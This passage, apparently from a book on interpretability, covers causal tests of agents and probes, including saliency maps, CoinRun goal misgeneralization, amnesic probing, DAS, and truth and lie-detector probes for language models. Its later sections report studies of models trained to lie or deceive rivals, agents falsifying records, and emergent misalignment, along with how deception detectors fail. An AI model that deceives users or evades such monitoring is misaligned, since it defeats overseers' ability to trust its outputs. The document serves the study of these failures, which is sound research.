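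Finally, the researcher can change the activations. The memory transplant and memory erasure described earlier changed the whole memory at once. A more precise edit changes only the activations that encode one variable. If the action then changes as it would for a different value of that variable, this is evidence that the encoded information helps produce the action.

Suppose three robots all slow on most icy floors. The first infers ice from shine and slips, and slows when it estimates that the probability of ice is above one half. The second slows in response to shine alone. The third computes the same estimate of ice as the first, but its speed depends only on shine.

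| Experiment | Infers ice | Follows shine | Encodes ice, follows shine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a matt floor and draw it shiny | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Draw shine on a dry floor | Slows, then speeds up if it does not slip | Stays slow | Stays slow |
| Lower the friction, hold the history fixed | No change | No change | No change |
| Lower the friction, keep the image matt, let the robot walk on | Slows after a slip | No change | No change |
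| Probe the memory for ice among floors that look alike | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Edit the estimate of ice, leave the activations for shine alone | Speed changes | No estimate to edit | No change |

Freezing the floor, the most obvious experiment, does not separate the three robots. Drawing shine on a dry floor identifies the first, because that robot speeds up again when it doesn't slip. With the probabilities used earlier, its belief in ice falls to 65.5 percent after one step without a slip and 28.5 percent after two. The other two robots behave identically, so no experiment on the world or the image can separate them. Telling them apart requires a probe or an edit to the activations.

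### Saliency maps and the experiments behind them

Researchers often explain agents without any such experiment, using importance maps like those for the Pong agents, also called saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims. All 46 treated the highlighted regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of those three, the evidence was more saliency maps from additional games, so only two involved changing what the image showed.

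Some of the claims were also hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove that.

Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to show what the maps leave out:

game state → pixels → network output → action → behaviour over time

The first arrow is the function that draws the game's pixels from its state. Software makes a saliency map by blurring, masking or recolouring some pixels, or by calculating the effect of a tiny change to them. The pixels then have a second cause besides the game state, and the resulting image may be one the game could never draw, so the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues therefore change the game state and let the game draw the new frame. They also sort interventions into three classes by what changes.

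| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

A fat-hand intervention alters other relevant things besides the one the experimenter meant to change. A semantics-preserving intervention, which leaves the concept unchanged, gives the clearest prediction. If an explanation mentions only the concept, the agent's response should stay the same.

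Atrey and colleagues first tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The claim is that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap that lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map of an agent they trained did highlight the tunnel. They then shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept it intact. The highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle left along with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. The highlighting therefore depended on location and not just on the presence of a tunnel.

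This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the experiment measured only how the highlighting changed. Recording where the agent sent the ball after each shift would have tested the claim directly.

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might use the score as a guide, because the game is deterministic and a given score could tell the agent where it was along a familiar route. They changed the score in four ways:

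- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it at every step

Reward fell by different amounts under all four interventions, usually because the agent died early, so the agent depends on the displayed score. This is surprising, since few people would have included the score in a description of how the agent avoids enemies. But the experiment does not establish that the agent uses the score to navigate, because a countdown from 3,000 could also disrupt the network by being unfamiliar. The saliency maps hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27 across the interventions.

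The last hypothesis was that the agent picks out nearby enemies, because enemies near the player seemed more salient. Over 1,000 frames, distance from the player was at most weakly related to saliency for each of the five enemies. Moving the enemies nearer or farther also had no detectable effect on saliency. The apparent pattern was largely an illusion, and checking the correlation could have revealed this before any experiment.

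### The coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through generated levels to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents from images on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The explanation "it goes to the coin" would have predicted almost everything a successful agent did on these levels. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

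The agent went to the wrong place but still avoided obstacles, which makes this result easier to interpret than the collapse of the Pong agents. If the unfamiliar images had disrupted the network's behavior in general, the agent would probably have run into enemies or got stuck.

The success rate alone would have been misleading, because a coin placed at random often lies on the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another experiment, in which a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of hazards. Langosco and colleagues had a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even their agents trained with the coin always at the end did somewhat better than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence.

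Moving right and moving to the end wall are both possible proxies for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell the two apart. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "move right" and rules out "move to the wall".

The training method also uses a critic, a network that predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An analyst who used these predictions to explain the agent would have concluded that its goal was to reach the wall, although the policy did not stop there.

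In a maze experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

Whether the agent tracks the coin or a proxy depends on whether the two were ever separated in training. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for an agent to pursue it anywhere. An analyst can therefore search the training levels, before running a test, for cases where the variable and the proxy differ. If there are none, the reward did not favor tracking the variable over the proxy.

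### Why a variable can be decodable and unused

Similarly, a network can encode information that is irrelevant to its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. Their network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it from the network's activations well above chance.

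The network has to compress the whole string into a list of numbers, and the training loss does not penalise it for leaving traces of the *c* in that list. Smaller networks kept less of this information but did the main task equally well. Similarly, a robot with a large memory might retain the colour of every floor it crosses even if colour never affects its speed.

The same happened with real sentences. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe for tense scored 82.8 percent on a network trained on this version and 82.9 percent on a matching network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word vectors learned beforehand on other text. With vectors learned from scratch, the scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent,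 still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A high score can also come from the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which a probe could predict only by memorising which word had which label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

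| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate but could learn almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what the activations encode. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. The same difficulty arises for a variable such as friction, which describes a whole episode. Control tasks also don't show whether the network uses the information that a probe finds.

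Amnesic probing tests use by removing the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on the activations of the language model BERT and then removed the direction the probe relied on. For a single direction w, the edited activations are

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

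| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
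| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's word accuracy was about 94 percent with no properties removed. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower word accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with about 4 for the random control. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word accuracy.

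The random control matters most in the first row, because BERT has 768 directions at this point and removing any 738 of them ruins its predictions. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the removed labels back and retrained its final layers. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but for grammatical relations it reached only 73.8 percent, so the procedure had also removed other useful information.

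The result for phrase boundaries does not rule out that BERT uses them in an earlier layer. When the word to be predicted was hidden from the model, as it is during training, removing the boundary information lowered its score by about one point, slightly more than the random control did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a model may keep performing well because it stores the same information elsewhere or has another way to reach the answer. Erasing every linear trace also leaves any information that only a nonlinear probe could detect. For the icy-floor robot, the greater danger is removing too much. Erasing the information about ice would also erase most of the information about shine, so a change in speed would not show which loss had caused it.

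### Swapping a variable between two runs

An interchange intervention replaces information instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input and copies one part of the source's activations into the base run. If v is a direction of length one that encodes the variable, the edited activations are

h′ = h_base + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base) v

The rest of the base run's activations at that point stay the same. If the direction encodes what the network uses, the output should become what it would be if the base input had the source's value of that variable.

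Whether the test can distinguish a variable from its proxy depends on the choice of base and source. With a dry matt base and an icy shiny source, the robot should slow after the swap whether the direction carries ice or shine. A better pair is a dry polished base, on which the robot slows, and an icy matt source. After this swap, the robot should stay slow if the direction carries ice and speed up if it carries shine.

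Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by training. The researcher writes a simple causal model, such as "ice leads to low speed", which predicts the output after each swap. DAS then adjusts a rotation of the activations until swapping the chosen coordinates produces those outputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the rotated activations also include a part for activity irrelevant to the behaviour. The usual measure, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls intervention interchange accuracy, compares the network's outputs after the swaps with the causal model's predictions. A score of 1 means they always agree.

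With the original DAS method, researchers had to search by hand for the number of dimensions a variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

Even when a variable gets a perfect score, its name may be wrong. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, one network had to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". DAS found a part of the activations that perfectly matched a variable for whether entailment held, but that part broke down into the identities of the two words. In another task, a variable for whether two objects were the same did not break down this way. Like the entailment variable, a direction called "ice" might turn out to contain separate records of shine and slipping.

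The search can also find a match too easily if researchers allow mappings more complex than a rotation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to the causal model being tested. In that case, the mapping performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

### Linear probes that fail under intervention

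Researchers often fit a linear probe and then edit the activations along the direction it finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, November 2026) showed that the usual fitting method, ordinary least squares, can find a direction that decodes well but hardly affects the output. Ordinary least squares minimizes squared error without penalizing large weights.

Their explanation starts by describing the activations in terms of principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other and uncorrelated across the data. The probe's weight on each one then has a simple formula:

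w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the sample covariance between the activation along that direction and the variable, σ² is the variance along that direction, and n is the number of examples. The parameter λ sets the penalty on large weights. It is zero for ordinary least squares and positive for ridge regression.

Even when a direction is unrelated to the variable, their covariance in a finite sample is not exactly zero. Its typical size is σ · σ_f / √n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the variable. Dividing by σ² gives an unpenalised weight of about σ_f / (σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, an irrelevant direction with σ = 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with σ = 0.01 gets about 1.1. A penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces these weights to about 0.005 and 0.0001.

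The probe's direction therefore lies largely along directions in which the activations barely vary. Swapping values along it changes the activations very little, and mostly in directions that the network doesn't use.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states, for which the correct belief state can be calculated exactly. The other was Llama-2-7B completing the birth years of 8,000 people. The errors below are comparable only within each network, and lower is better.

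| Network | Method | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.002 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

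In both networks, the unpenalised probe had the lowest decoding error and the highest error after intervention. For Llama, that second error was the same as with no intervention.

Testing the probe on new data exposed the problem in Llama, where the decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in the small transformer. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe still decoded new data about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet editing along its direction had virtually no effect. Sampling noise cannot explain this result, because the main experiment on that network used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues leave open what causes the small covariances in that network.

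Their remedy is to fit ridge probes with a range of penalties and keep the one that works best under intervention, instead of the one that decodes best. If the penalty is too large, the intervention becomes less effective again. The good agreement with DAS is informative because the ridge probes were trained only to decode, and interventions were used only to choose among about a dozen of them.

Even the best ridge probe only about halved the intervention error in Llama, and the theory covers probes for continuous quantities, while most probes sort examples into categories. Still, the result shows that a failed edit doesn't prove the network ignores a variable. If a researcher edits a walking robot's activations along an unpenalised probe for slope and the gait stays the same, the network may still use slope, because the probe may have found the wrong direction.

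### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

A probe's direction can also mix information that affects the output with information that doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction and a strength that depends on the input.

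Tiwari and colleagues studied the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it answered "True" or "False" to factual statements after being instructed to answer wrongly. An existing probe could distinguish true statements from false ones. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features separately by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

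They then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that matched only the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, with 12.2 percent of answers flipped by removing shared features and 8.5 percent by removing probe-only ones.

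The title overstates the separation between decoding and causing. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the direction did affect the model. Choosing features only by the angle of their directions failed, but choosing them by both angle and how strongly each was active flipped 17.6 percent with only 16 features.

The flips show that these features push the model toward answering "True", but not that the features represent truth. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent. The evidence also comes mainly from one layer of one model.

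### When the intervention misleads

An intervention can change several signals at once. Freezing the floor, for example, makes it shine and makes the robot slip. The researcher can separate the two signals' effects on the robot by testing all four combinations of shine and slipping. The tests with only one signal show whether that signal is enough by itself to change its action, and the test with both shows whether the robot's response to one depends on the other.

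Unfamiliar inputs complicated the Pong results, and they are unavoidable when testing two variables that always went together in training. As a control, the researcher can make an equally strange change to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the ceiling. If the robot still walks normally, unfamiliarity alone is a less likely explanation for its reaction to the floor.

When an agent has memory, the effects of one intervention remain in that memory, so the next test starts from a different state. Atrey and colleagues mention this as a limit of their method. The researcher can avoid the problem by restoring a saved copy of both the simulator and the memory before each test.

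Edits to activations can create states that the network never reaches by itself. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work warning that such edits may activate pathways the network does not normally use. Suppose two activations in a robot are x, which is 1 on ice and −1 on dry floor, and y, which is always 0. Later layers ignore x but would slow the robot if y were positive. Ice is therefore decodable and unused. Now the researcher swaps values along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, from an icy source (1, 0) into a dry base (−1, 0):

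h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · v = (0, 1)

The robot slows because the edit has set y to 1, a value that never occurs in normal operation. It would also slow if v carried the information about ice that the robot uses, so the result can be mistaken for evidence that v does. DAS is especially prone to this error because it searches for whatever direction produces the predicted output. Swapping x alone would leave the speed unchanged, and comparing the edited activations with those from ordinary runs would show that y is 1 only after the edit.

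## Truth labels and what a language model takes to be true

The Gemma probe that Tiwari and colleagues analyzed was a truth probe, which separates true statements from false ones. Researchers hope to use such probes to detect when a language model asserts something its training gives it reason to reject. But truth is a privileged variable, a fact about the world that is not among the model's inputs, so a probe that predicts it may be relying on a proxy.

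### Building a truth probe

A researcher starts with short statements that an outside source can settle, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and labels each one true or false. The model processes every statement, and the researcher records its activations at one layer, usually at the last token. In the simplest method, the probe's direction is the difference between two averages:

w = mean activations for true statements − mean activations for false statements

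A new statement with activations h gets the score h · w. Another common method is logistic regression, which adjusts w until 1/(1 + e^(−h·w)) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fits a logistic regression probe to 70 percent of each dataset and tests it on the rest.

Most studies report the AUROC, the ranking score that Jaderberg and colleagues used for their Capture the Flag probes. Chance is 0.5, and a probe that scores below that tends to rank false statements above true ones.

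*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes it unlikely that the probes in a well-known 2023 result succeeded by picking up on wording. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, including negated ones, and tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. Accuracy was 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of the model Llama 2. A classifier given only the wording, with the same training and test data, scored 0.50. The activations must therefore contain something the model learned in training. This transfer to a new topic is strong evidence for truth probes, though what the model learned could be something other than truth.

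### Labels that record what researchers know

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that the labels record the researchers' choices. A map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. A model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for calling the sentence true or false, but a probe with only those two labels must assign one.

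They therefore added a third class, "neither", for statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their other statements came from databases of cities, medicines and word meanings. In tests on 16 models, ordinary two-label probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false, even though they could abstain when the score was unclear.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method trains separate probes for true, false and neither, and uses every token of a statement instead of only the last. It transferred better to new topics. The "true" and "false" directions were nearly independent. Their effective rank averaged 1.93, where 1 means the directions lie on a single line and 2 means they are independent. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one scale, the directions would point in exactly opposite ways and the rank would be 1.

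A probe for the third class could detect that a name is unfamiliar without detecting anything about the statement's truth. The third class also doesn't change the other labels, so "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labeled true for all 16 models, whether or not a given model learned it.

The same study tested the directions by steering, that is, by adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. It steered just before the word that makes the statement true or false, and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for the new method and 0.16 for the difference of averages, so these directions affect the model's output. The measure does not include the sign of the effect, so it does not show that steering towards "true" makes the correct word more likely. A third probe scored 0.41 but transferred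 poorly, so an effect under steering does not guarantee that a probe works on new topics.

### Other things a truth probe could follow

Several quantities coincide with truth in ordinary datasets, and a probe fitted there could follow any of them.

| Candidate | Where it coincides with truth | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own belief | Facts the model knows | Wrong answers the model endorses |
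| Plausibility or likelihood | True statements paired with unlikely falsehoods | A prompt that makes the false answer more likely |
| Common opinion | Uncontroversial facts | Popular misconceptions and the errors of past eras |
| The answer the model is about to give | Tasks that call for truthful answers | A task that calls for false answers |
| Compliance with instructions | Ordinary requests for correct answers | A correct answer in a forbidden format |

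"Belief" has a looser meaning here than it does for robots' belief states, because nobody can calculate which beliefs a language model's training data justify. Researchers usually define a language model's beliefs by how it answers questions.

Careful labelling can remove some of these alternatives. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its training labels so that they cannot be predicted from features of the answer alone. The model's own belief remains as an alternative, because it also depends on the question.

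### Wrong answers that the model stands by

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied wrong answers that a model can identify as wrong. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, yet answer correctly when asked separately where Clinton was born. They collected such answers and let the model continue writing to see whether it would retract them. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted at most 26 percent of them.

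The probes were trained on three unrelated sets of questions, with labels for whether each answer was correct. On the new answers, they predicted correctness poorly but retraction much better. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure the model's momentary belief, which can differ from what it answers in a separate conversation.

Steering supports a causal link. Moving the activations at the end of the answer towards "incorrect" made the models retract over 70 percent of all answers, including correct ones, and moving them towards "correct" cut retraction to nearly zero. The direction therefore controls whether the model stands by an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. This could be called "belief", but "readiness to commit" would also fit the results.

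*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) compares the correctness of a model's answers with the model's own verdict on them. Lu had four models answer maths and film questions eight times each, and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether its answer was correct. The informative cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

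A short calculation shows what to expect from a probe in these cases. Let c be the average change in activations when an answer is correct instead of wrong, and j the change when the model endorses it instead of rejecting it. Suppose the two effects simply add. A probe fitted to the difference between correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones then has the direction c + j. A wrong, endorsed answer differs from a correct, rejected one by j − c, so its score is higher by

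(j − c) · (c + j) = ‖j‖² − ‖c‖²

The probe therefore scores the wrong answer higher whenever the model's judgment changes the activations more than correctness does, even if every training label was right.

Lu fitted probes to correctness labels in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. When Lu separated the effect of the model's verdict from that of correctness, the verdict direction transferred every time, while the correctness direction always scored below 0.5. Adjusting for the answer's likelihood and length did not remove this gap.

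These results come from a sample selected for the model's confident verdicts, so they do not show how often probes go wrong in ordinary use. They still weaken the argument from transfer, because a probe for the model's own judgement also transfers. Lu found the same pattern on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around plausible misinformation, but did not test common opinion separately from the model's verdict.

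*Not One Belief* (2026) adds a test over time by fitting a truth probe to a model's first answer, freezing the probe, and applying it again after the user replies. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept, although the correct answer had not changed.

### Statements that only the character believes

A model playing Darwin can assert that an invisible "aether" carries light. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether playing such a role also changes a truth probe's reading. For each of 15 historical characters, it compares false statements that the character would have believed with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, only the character's belief differs between them.

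The scores are scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When told that many experts disagree, the model defended these beliefs only 14 percent of the time.

The contrasting case was a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which led it to behave harmfully on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The probe's scores for false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56 percent of the false statements in a wider test. After a more thorough method of character training, a model defended 62 percent of the character's beliefs, but the probe's scores for those beliefs rose by only 0.12. How firmly a model defends a statement therefore does not reliably predict the probe's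 score.

The comparison between 0.05 and 0.28 is imperfect because the two figures concern different statements. After fine-tuning in character, the false historical beliefs scored 0.43 on average, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, which was already more than a third of the way from false to true. The beliefs' plausibility could explain this, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may follow coherence or likelihood.

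### When the correct answer is also the expected one

Truth probes matter most when a model has learned to output falsehoods, but researchers often fit them where the model is supposed to be truthful. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a simple game to show why this is a problem. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A code that changes on every trial assigns a letter to each value, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

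On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A researcher who labels the trials by truth and one who labels them by expected answer have identical data, and their software will fit the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Here two labels coincide, whereas the aliasing described earlier concerned states and histories. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's two scores must add up to one:

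AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used rewards to train the model Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival a false answer. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together then had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on last-layer activations from rival trials, so those activations still encoded the true bit. Probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations, from which an analyst might wrongly conclude that training had taught the model to hide the truth.

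The true bit equals the expected answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of the expected answer and the user's role can reproduce that rule, so the second kind of probe is not simply combining the two.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The better probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy carried forward from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against a simple copy. Jayabahu instructed the model to deceive in this version, because training with rewards had failed to produce deception.

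Checking a probe on more honest examples doesn't solve the problem. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted under that prompt with one fitted under a different prompt. Both scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

A probe fitted on cases where the model answers truthfully can still track the truth when the model answers falsely. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in middle layers, usually gave the correct answer even when the model did not. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those in its training data.

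Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also decoded the true bit in middle layers and gave its reverse only in later layers, as expected if later layers mainly prepare the output. A probe's result therefore depends on which layer it reads. Decoding the bit does not show that the model uses it. Steering along the direction that perfectly decoded the bit made at most 2 in 1,000 of the trained Gemma's answers truthful.

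### Lies need a label for belief

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Researchers can use a database to check whether the statement is false, but they do not observe the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. A model trained to give wrong answers to a user named Alice may have learned to do so automatically, without aiming to mislead her. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change its belief, so that its false answer is sincere.

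In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to obtain better examples. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. One treats every user as a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, then denies this in its answer.

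They tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities, and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. On lies that a prompt requested, the detectors' median scores were 0.81 to 0.85, and across 31 models they tended to do better on more capable ones. On the trained lies, the detectors scored 0.50 to 0.65.

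A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favours it, because Cooney and colleagues selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief. They point out that a researcher must already have some way of detecting the lie to prove that a model holds the contrary belief. The available examples therefore exclude lies that no known method can detect. Cooney and colleagues still think that weak detectors could help in an audit alongside other evidence.

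Cooney and colleagues also revised a prominent earlier result, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Correcting a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold lowered the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2 percent.

A probe can also detect deception from the text alone. *AgentDecept* (2026) replays records of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probes that model's activations. The probe achieves an AUROC of 0.979 at identifying records that a judge marked as containing falsification. Because it has no access to Gemini's activations, it must be detecting evidence in the records rather than reading Gemini's beliefs. However, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of neutral turns, the probe finds only 18.9 percent of the falsified records.

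### False statements that deceive nobody

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on harmless text that resembles deception. One probe was trained on data instructing the model to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. The texts included sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor reciting a liar's line. Gupta and colleagues labelled them all honest because nobody was trying to mislead anyone.

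The probes flagged 87 to 100 percent of these texts as deceptive. They did better when the model paraphrased or translated a lie or played a visiting alien, flagging fewer than 36 percent. For texts in which a medieval peasant describes the world, the role-play probe flagged 96 percent and the instruction probe 4 percent, so the two probes evidently measure different things even though they share a name.

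Whether a lie detector is wrong to flag the peasant's statements depends on how a lie is defined. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) labels similar statements as lies. In its experiments, three models played 15 characters with false beliefs, including a medieval physician and a flat-earther. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user receives the same false information either way. Under this definition, a detector that flags the peasant is correct.

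In the first test, each false answer followed the character's prompt and each true answer followed the ordinary assistant's prompt. A probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test put both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests made truth run against a possible proxy:

- **Likelihood:** examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer.
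- **Character's belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for square brackets, and the right answer appears as "(13)" while the wrong one appears as "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with probes described by their training data.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
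|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
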